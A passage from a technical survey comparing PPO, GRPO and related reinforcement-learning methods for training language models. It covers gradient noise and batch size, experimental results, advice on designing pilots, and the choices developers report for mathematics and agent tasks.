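Whether a critic is worth the resources it uses depends partly on how many answers go into each update. Wei and colleagues explain this by noting that a gradient's length has little effect on optimisers such as Adam, so what matters is how closely the direction estimated from a batch matches that of the true policy gradient $g$.

Their first quantity is *alignment*, $c$, the cosine of the angle between $g$ and the average of the estimates over infinitely many batches. It is 1 if the estimates point the right way on average, and a critic's bootstrapping errors lower it. The other is the *noise scale*, $\nu$, the variance of the gradient from a single answer divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine between the estimate and $g$ is approximately

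$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Noise doesn't change the estimate's average component along $g$, but it adds components in other directions. This lengthens the estimate by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$ and divides the cosine by the same factor. More answers bring this factor closer to 1, but they can't raise the cosine above $c$.

The better method can change with batch size. In an invented example, GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, a heavily bootstrapped PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=400$, and a lightly bootstrapped PPO has $c=0.98$ and $\nu=3{,}000$.

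| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version at 6,000 answers per update and the lightly bootstrapped one only at about 21,000. In general, if $r$ is the square of GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's, the two curves cross at

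$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-r\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{r-1}$$

When the two alignments are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the crossing can lie beyond any practical batch size. The two cosines are then almost the same at large batches, so training ends with about the same result either way.

Longer tasks can need larger batches. Suppose an answer takes $H$ actions, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the expected squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is at most $C$ for every action. The plain policy gradient multiplies the reward by a sum of $H$ such terms. Each term averages to zero given everything before it, so the products of different terms also average to zero and the expected squared length of the sum is at most $CH$. This gives

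$$\nu\le\frac{CH}{\lVert g\rVert^2}-1$$

If the true gradient doesn't shrink, the bound allows the noise scale to grow in proportion to the length of the task, but doesn't prove that it does. The bound applies to the policy gradient without a baseline, so it doesn't exactly cover GRPO or PPO.

Wei and colleagues measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The policy swings up and balances a pole in Pendulum and moves a jointed runner in HalfCheetah. Lengthening the task from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The cosine formula predicted the measured values well, with a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO in the HalfCheetah measurements, as the theory assumes, but it had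 the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons.

### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to test whether the ranking changes with batch size. Most were small control runs, with five random seeds each and up to 65,536 attempts per update. The other 96 trained language models. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 800 updates with three seeds, giving answers of at most 4,096 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for 200 updates with one seed on terminal tasks of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

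PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss and the same number of answers per update. PPO drew one answer per prompt, and GRPO drew 16 except in the smallest batches. The PPO runs used the length-adaptive $\lambda$ rule with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, which leaves the first token with almost none, 14% or 51% of the reward's weight, respectively. The table gives average test scores in percent.

| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
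|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led at small batches, and GRPO caught up at larger ones. In mathematics, from 1,024 answers per update, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and matched the other PPO versions. On terminal tasks, it caught up only at 2,048. The control tasks mostly followed the same pattern. In Pendulum, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO when the task lasted 5 actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. In HalfCheetah at 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at the largest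 batch.

Much of the critic's benefit seems to come from its use as a baseline. In the control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping ($\lambda=1$) scored almost exactly the same as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size.

PPO is more efficient than GRPO when compute is limited. On the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 answers per update matched the test score of GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18–29% less compute, because it didn't have to train a critic.

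The 91 hours leave out about 50 hours of pretraining the critic. The PPO runs shared that pretraining, but a team planning a single run would have to count all of it, making the comparison about 141 hours against 342. The estimates also assume efficient hardware use and leave out idle time, so a real run could take more hours with either method.

A more serious caveat is that PPO's saving holds only on the test benchmarks, where the two runs tied. On 500 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, GRPO scored 61.5% and PPO 56.1%. GRPO with a batch size of 512 also trained on four times as many answers as GRPO with 128 over the same 200 updates, and nobody tested whether GRPO at 128 would have caught up with more updates. The policy's learning rate was the same at every batch size, which may have limited performance at the larger sizes.

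Wei and colleagues used only one training seed for the terminal tasks, so their error bars reflect variation between evaluations, not between training runs. Their critics also received privileged information: the reference solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. An ordinary critic came within 0.3 points of the privileged one on the mathematics test average, but they didn't try one on the terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest. They measured alignment and noise only in the control tasks, so the language-model results fit the theory but don't test it directly.

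### Larger updates on the same hardware

A larger batch generates answers more efficiently, but it also uses more answers per update. Training time is the number of answers needed to reach a target divided by the number processed per hour, so Li and colleagues compare the proportional increases in these two numbers. A larger batch saves time only if it raises the answers per hour by a larger factor than the answers needed.

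One experiment measured how long a 30-billion-parameter model took to reach about 77% on two AIME competitions when trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, always with eight answers per prompt.

| Answers per update | Learning rate ($\times10^{-6}$) | Answers needed | Relative speed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 123,000 | 1.00 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 123,000 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 2.8 | 123,000 | 1.41 | 8.4 |
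| 16,384 | 4.0 | 197,000 | 1.30 | 14.7 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 205,000 | 1.17 | 16.9 |

Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192 answers cut the time by 29%, but doubling it again lengthened it. The time also depends heavily on the learning rate. In the last row, with twice the batch size and the old learning rate, the run processed answers faster but took 42% longer to reach the target.

The learning rates in the first four rows grow with the square root of the batch size $B$. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, this typical size falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$, so the useful part of each step grows with $\sqrt B$. Raising the learning rate by the same factor makes the progress per update proportional to $B$, which keeps the progress per answer constant.

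The rule stops working once the noise no longer dominates. In Li and colleagues' GRPO runs, the gradient's length fell almost as $1/\sqrt B$ as the batch grew to 8,192 answers, and then more slowly. Applying Wei and colleagues' formula for the length to the last doubling, from 16,384 to 32,768 answers, gives a noise scale of roughly 30,000 answers. This estimate is crude, but it also predicts the slope at smaller batches quite well. If it is right, even an update with 1,024 answers would have a cosine of only about 0.2 with the direction it is estimating.

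PPO followed the square-root rule from 256 to 2,048 answers per update, but not at 4,096. Increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 answers let PPO generate 2.29 times as many answers per hour, a larger gain than in the GRPO runs. But larger batches barely reduced the critic's gradient, so the best batch size for the policy may not be the best for the critic.

Li and colleagues checked accuracy only at intervals and counted the 2,048-answer run as reaching the target at 76.72%, so the difference between 8.4 and 9.5 hours is less certain than the large penalty for leaving the learning rate unchanged.

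Khatri and colleagues found a different advantage of large batches in much longer runs, a higher final accuracy. They fitted accuracy as an S-shaped function of compute, estimating its ceiling and the compute needed to make half the total gain. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers per update raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 and the compute needed for half the gain from about 2,500 to about 10,900 GPU-hours. (One passage in the paper gives the larger batch as 2,048 prompts, but the other figures count answers.) Three repeated runs suggest an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the difference in ceilings is probably real but not large.

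Such curves can predict the outcome of a long run. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted accuracy at 100,000. A short comparison could have favoured the wrong setting, because the smaller batch was ahead early on.

It is less clear why the large batch started so slowly, when Li and colleagues saw no loss of progress per answer in a similar range. The learning rate may partly explain this. Khatri and colleagues list a single value for their runs, and if they kept it for the larger batch, each answer would have contributed less. The higher ceiling could still come from less noise late in training, when only small improvements remain.

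### Prompts, answers per prompt and updates

A run with $P$ prompts per update, $G$ answers per prompt and $M$ updates samples $P\times G\times M$ answers, so under a fixed sampling budget, increasing one of these means reducing another. For example, a budget of about a million answers is enough for 2,048 updates with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, or 64 updates with 32 prompts and 512 answers per prompt.

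*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared such divisions using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The main runs trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, one easy and one hard. Before training, the model solved each easy problem in 30–60% of attempts and each hard problem in at most about 6%. Group sizes ranged from 8 to 2,048.

The best number of answers per prompt increased with the total budget. Accuracy improved quickly with small groups of answers and then levelled off, while large groups started more slowly but reached higher accuracy. The best number stopped increasing at about 512 on the easy set and at a smaller number on the hard set. With 500 easy training problems instead of 6,000, groups of 512 led to overfitting and the best size was 256.

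On easy problems, larger groups mainly increased the share that the policy solved in all four attempts, while on hard problems they increased the share it solved at least once. But very large groups wasted much of the budget on hard problems that stayed unsolved, and smaller groups left more updates for problems the policy could learn to solve.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the value of large groups to interference between problems, which Qu and colleagues also described. If the policy trained on a single problem, theory would favour more updates rather than larger groups. With thousands of problems, larger groups made progress more even across problems and left fewer of them with a pass rate near zero.

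The number of prompts per update mattered less than the group size, as long as it was large enough for stable training. On the easy set, accuracy varied by 9.2% across group sizes and by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the hard set, the ranges were 3.1% and 2.2%, so neither choice clearly mattered more. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing a group size to suit the budget, then the smallest number of prompts that trains stably, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

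The other two studies found that group size hardly matters. Khatri and colleagues tried 8 to 32 answers per prompt with the total batch size fixed, and the fitted ceilings differed by little more than their margin of error. Li and colleagues got similar learning curves with groups of 8 and 16. Both studies tested a narrow range, in which Cheng and colleagues would expect only modest differences.

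The studies also count answers differently. Li and colleagues count only those that remain after discarding groups with uniform rewards, while Cheng and colleagues count every answer they sample. At a pass rate of 1%, about 80 of 1,024 sampled answers remain with groups of eight, and about 490 with groups of 64. Both samples contain about ten correct answers, so most of the additional answers kept with the larger groups are wrong. Dividing the budget differently can therefore change the results per GPU-hour considerably, even when it seems to make no difference per retained answer.

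## How to choose a method and test the choice

Six questions can narrow the choice before training starts. They begin with the task, which a developer can seldom change, and end with hardware, which a developer can change by spending money. This order is a judgement that no experiment has tested. In the table, published experiments support the steps marked "measured", and the steps marked "inferred" extend those results to untested cases.

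| Question | What follows from the answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does a checker or a reward model give the score? | With a reward model, arrange an independent judge and a stopping rule first | Measured for PPO, best-of-$n$ and expert iteration |
| How do pass rates vary across prompts? | If the policy almost never succeeds, change the prompts or add hints before comparing optimisers | Measured on graph and mathematics problems |
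| How long and costly is one answer? | Long, costly answers favour a critic, and short ones favour groups or fine-tuning | Measured on terminal tasks with one seed, inferred elsewhere |
| Can the policy resume a partial answer? | If so, and if answers are short, continuations can replace the critic | Measured up to 1,024 tokens, inferred beyond |
| How much memory is there? | If a full-sized critic doesn't fit, use groups, fine-tuning or a smaller critic | Calculated |
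| How many answers can each update use? | Small batches favour PPO, and large ones favour GRPO | Measured in mathematics and terminal tasks, though the crossover for a new task is inferred |

### Answering the questions

Sampling sixteen answers to each of 300 prompts gives an initial estimate of the pass rates. Their spread across prompts matters more than their average. If every prompt has a pass rate of 0.3, 94% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. If the policy always solves 30% of the prompts and never solves the rest, the average is the same but no group contains both.

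Sixteen failures don't prove that the model can't solve a prompt, because a prompt with a pass rate of 17% still fails sixteen times in a row about 5% of the time. If another 64 answers to each of these prompts also fail, the pass rate that would produce only failures 5% of the time drops below 4%.

Pass rates change during training, and sampling them again is expensive. Shen and colleagues keep a running estimate that treats the critic's prediction for a prompt as if it were a few extra attempts:

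$$\hat p=\frac{S+n_c\,p_c}{N+n_c}$$

Here $S$ is the number of successes in $N$ attempts, $p_c$ is the critic's predicted pass rate, and $n_c$ is the number of attempts the prediction is weighted as. With two successes in eight attempts, a prediction of 0.5 and $n_c=8$, the estimate is 0.375. Old attempts gradually lose weight as the policy changes.

The time counted for each answer should include any waiting, such as for tools and sandboxes. When Wei and colleagues replayed terminal tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, one H100 generated 1,583 tokens per second, a rate that accounts for an average of 2.6 seconds of sandbox time per turn.

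Monte-Carlo value estimation requires resuming from partway through an attempt. A model that only writes text can always do this. An agent also needs its environment restored, including files and running processes, and nobody can undo a message sent to a live website. Game simulators are easier to restart, and Yu and colleagues got their highest scores in both 2048 and Sokoban from PPO with a Monte-Carlo critic. Even when resuming is possible, the continuations can take a lot of compute. With $m$ equal steps and $K$ continuations from the start of each, the extra text equals about $K(m+1)/2$ full answers. For a 30-turn task with $K=9$, that is about 140 extra attempts for each one the policy trains on.

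The largest batch size the budget allows is the total number of answers divided by the number of updates the run needs. For example, 200,000 answers and 200 updates allow 1,000 answers per update. In Wei and colleagues' runs, GRPO had caught up with lightly bootstrapped PPO at about that size in mathematics, but needed twice as many answers on terminal tasks.

### Running the pilot

The first pilot should be iterative fine-tuning, because it is the easiest method to build and may be good enough. Tuning it properly means using short rounds with fresh samples, capping the number of right answers per prompt, and searching over learning rates and numbers of passes. Chaudhry tuned neither the cap nor the resampling schedule, and almost any other method looks worthwhile when compared with a baseline as weak as his.

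The method being tested against the fine-tuning baseline then gets the same number of GPU-hours. That total should include critic pretraining, continuations sampled for value estimates, and failed tuning runs. Failed runs should count because they can be common. More than a third of the PPO runs in Mukobi and colleagues' sweep diverged. If the baseline got ten tuning runs, the method being tested should get about ten too.

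Both methods need several training seeds, and three is a practical minimum. Wei and colleagues treat two methods as tied unless the gap between their average scores exceeds twice its standard error, $2\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two averages. On mathematics tasks with four answers per update, heavily bootstrapped PPO scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO, but the standard errors were 1.2 and 0.5, which put the threshold at 2.6 points, so the result was a tie. At 1,024 answers per update, the standard errors were at most 0.2, so the threshold was below 0.6 points.

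Short pilots can miss a real difference. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a PPO-style method called SAO with an improved GRPO. The two scored about the same until roughly 400 updates, when SAO pulled ahead, so a pilot of 200 updates would have shown no clear difference. It is therefore worth running at least one seed of each method to the full planned length, even if the others stop early.

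The pilot needs two sets of held-out prompts, one for choosing the best saved version of each policy and another for comparing the methods. If the same set does both jobs, the method with more saved versions has more chances to score well by luck.

### What to measure

With a group method, the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers shows how much of the sampling produces an update. It helps to count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, since all-right groups call for harder prompts and all-wrong groups for easier prompts or hints.

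If the method uses a critic, the most useful check is to compare the critic's predictions with sampled values. For each of 50 answers to different prompts, the program can sample 32 continuations from the prompt and 32 from each of the points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the answer. This takes about as many tokens as 4,000 full answers, so running the check once or twice per pilot is enough.

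Two comparisons test the critic. First, its predictions at the prompts should be higher where the policy succeeds more often. Shen and colleagues found that the predictions of a 35-billion-parameter model followed the measured rewards in this way. Second, the predictions within each answer should rise and fall with the sampled values. The difference between two averages of 32 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.125, so only changes larger than about 0.25 are informative. A critic that passes only the first test is useful as a baseline, and $\lambda$ should then be close to 1.

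A critic's explained variance can't replace this check. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, a critic that saw the reference solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, while an ordinary critic explained 53%. But the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems. Gonzalez traces unstable critics to answers that hit the length limit and to noisy rewards, so both belong in the training log.

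KL from the reference model matters most when a reward model gives the score, because it shows how far the policy has moved between quality checks. When sampling and training overlap, the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's token probabilities needs its own chart. The share of clipped tokens is not a safe substitute, since it stayed near zero in a baseline run by Hou and colleagues that collapsed after about 90 updates.

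The pilot should report both pass@1, the accuracy with one attempt, and pass@k at a larger $k$. With $m$ sampled answers to a prompt, of which $c$ are right, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

If two of 64 answers to a prompt are right, pass@1 is 3% and the estimate for pass@16 is 44%. Averaging these estimates over all held-out prompts is much less noisy than drawing 16 answers to each and counting the prompts with at least one right answer.

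### A 7B chat model with a reward model on eight GPUs

The four models of standard PPO need 252 GB, or 31.5 GB per GPU if the program divides them evenly across eight 80 GB GPUs. A 14 GB copy for sampling on each GPU leaves 34.5 GB per GPU for caches and activations, or 48.5 GB without the critic. Chat answers are short, so both setups fit and the choice doesn't depend on memory.

The first choice is RLOO with four answers to each of 128 prompts per update. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, RLOO did better than RAFT and was less affected by noisy rewards. It also doesn't need the critic that made many early PPO runs hard to tune. This choice assumes that these results will hold for another model and reward model. *AlpacaFarm* is a reason for caution, because PPO clearly beat expert iteration there.

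A blind comparison between the RLOO policy and the best policy from iterative fine-tuning, judged by people on 800 held-out prompts, could overturn this choice. RLOO is justified only if its policy wins at least 53.5% of the comparisons, about two standard errors more than half. The judges should see the version of each policy that did best in earlier quality checks, not the one with the highest reward. If the four scores in most groups are nearly equal, a reward model whose scores are more spread out will probably help more than a different optimiser.

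### Mathematics with a checker and large batches

Suppose the policy solves a typical prompt 30% of the time, and each update can use 2,048 answers. With eight answers for each of 256 prompts, about 241 of the 256 groups will contain both correct and incorrect answers at the start, so nearly all the samples contribute to the update.

GRPO is the first choice among the reinforcement-learning methods. It needs no critic, and at this batch size it should perform as well as PPO, as it did in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. *Li²SAO* (2026) also found that on single-turn reasoning, using a critic to assign credit to each token adds little over using one baseline for the whole answer.

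Shen and colleagues' critic beat a GRPO variant even though both methods sampled groups of answers, but chance might explain some of the lead. A PPO run with a bounded critic is therefore the right second alternative to test. If it beats GRPO by more than twice the standard error at equal GPU-hours, the critic is worth keeping.

Iterative fine-tuning may also be enough here, since Xiong and colleagues' version with clipping nearly matched GRPO. The comparison should report results on hard prompts separately, because fine-tuning usually falls behind on them.

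The share of mixed groups will fall as the policy improves. When a typical prompt reaches a 90% pass rate, only 57% of groups are mixed, or about 146 of the 256. At that point, adding harder prompts makes more sense than changing the method.

### Agent tasks with few affordable attempts

Suppose an agent uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and trains for 200 updates of 128 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in total. At the 1,583 tokens per second that Wei and colleagues measured, each attempt takes 38 seconds of GPU time, and the full run takes about 270 GPU-hours. The real figure will be lower because some of those tokens are tool output, which the policy doesn't have to generate. At 2,048 attempts per update, where GRPO caught up with PPO in their terminal runs, 200 updates would take about 4,300 GPU-hours by the same calculation.

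The first choice is PPO with one attempt per task and light bootstrapping, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With 128 attempts, each update can cover 128 different tasks with PPO, but only eight with GRPO in groups of 16. PPO performed best at this batch size in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, but their critics had access to the grading tests, so a team whose critic lacks such information should expect a smaller gain.

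Pretraining a critic can use much of a small budget of attempts. Wei and colleagues pretrained theirs on 250 batches of 64 attempts. Those 16,000 attempts would be 63% of the 25,600 in this example. Pretraining is easier to justify if several runs share the critic.

A test of 400 attempts before the main run could change the choice of method. The policy attempts each of 50 held-out tasks eight times, and the team compares the critic's predictions with the measured success rates. The critic should have a lower average squared error than a constant prediction equal to the average success rate. Sampling noise adds the same expected amount to both errors, so the comparison is fair. If the critic does no better than the constant, it isn't even a useful baseline, and the attempts are better used in groups on the same task.

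### What developers report choosing

Most developers of reasoning models have chosen methods without a critic, as in the mathematics case. DeepSeek introduced GRPO and used it for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lambert gives two claimed benefits of GRPO: it avoids learning a value function from a language model, for which research had no established best practice, and the training system doesn't have to hold another set of model weights. Both benefits concern the difficulty and resource use of training, and neither implies that group averages train a better policy. The first is also somewhat weaker now that several teams have published working critic recipes.

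Shen and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi, Xiaomi and the Intern-S2-Preview team as further examples of critic-free training. Practice varies more for chat models. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 first with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and later with PPO.

The Chinese company Z.ai made the opposite change for agents. According to the news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. Attempts at tasks had become so long that the team split them into pieces, and it couldn't easily average the pieces.

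Hou and colleagues, whose SAO method Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, give another reason. Attempts at agent tasks vary greatly in length. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai already trained its earlier model asynchronously to keep GPUs busy. Even with asynchronous training, GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and the policy keeps changing while the finished attempts wait. SAO samples one attempt per task and can train on it as soon as it finishes.

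SAO has no group to supply a baseline, so it depends on its critic. It pretrains the critic on a large set of attempts and updates it twice for every policy update. During training, it also freezes the critic's attention layers, which had produced very large gradients. It skips tool output when computing advantages because the policy didn't write that text. SAO also ignores any token whose probability differs too much in either direction between the trainer and the sampler, whereas PPO's usual clipping is one-sided.

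Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool, using 128 attempts per update. Averaged over four benchmarks, ordinary GRPO scored 67.7% before it collapsed at about 160 updates. GRPO with SAO's token masking scored 79.6%, and full SAO scored 83.6%. Masking therefore added about 12 points, and replacing groups with SAO's single attempts and critic added about four. On the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with masking scored 27.0%. Hou and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training runs.

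A team whose asynchronous GRPO run collapses should try the masking first, since it needs no critic. If the team then moves to one attempt per task, it shouldn't replace the critic with a simple average of past rewards. When Hou and colleagues used each problem's eight most recent rewards as the baseline, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition was 79.8%, compared with 97.3% for SAO.

Z.ai also used CompactionRL for GLM-5.2. In this method, an agent that is running out of context summarizes its work and continues from the summary, and the final reward trains both the work and the summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) uses PPO with one attempt per task because attempts with several summaries take even longer, which makes waiting for a group of attempts to finish worse. Each piece of an attempt also starts from a different summary, and a critic can give each piece its own value.

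Group-based methods such as GRPO can handle attempts split into pieces, but one that gives every piece of an attempt the same credit scored lower than CompactionRL on two benchmarks. With a 106-billion-parameter model, CompactionRL scored 66.4% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the GRPO-based method scored 61.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores were 26.2% and 21.3%.

It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the critic. When Li and colleagues kept the critic but stopped weighting every token equally in the loss, the scores fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, no better than those of the GRPO-based method. The change gave short summaries too much influence, and the critic did not make up for it.

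Z.ai's choice fits the agent case above but is weak evidence that PPO is better. The lead researchers on both papers were interns at Z.ai when they did the work, and neither paper compares GLM-5.2 trained with PPO to the same model trained with GRPO. Developers also choose what their existing software supports, and Lambert thinks data is the largest factor in whether a run succeeds. A strong model shows that its training method can work at that scale, but not that another method would have done worse.

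*Li²SAO*, which tries to reproduce the single-attempt approach without access to the large pretraining stage, is more useful to a small team. The reproduction fell behind early in training, and the paper traces the gap to the untrained critic. Its solution starts with groups, whose average rewards guide the policy while the critic learns, and makes one switch to single attempts when the critic's predictions are accurate enough. A team that can't run 16,000 attempts for pretraining could start the same way and use the 50-task test to decide when to switch.
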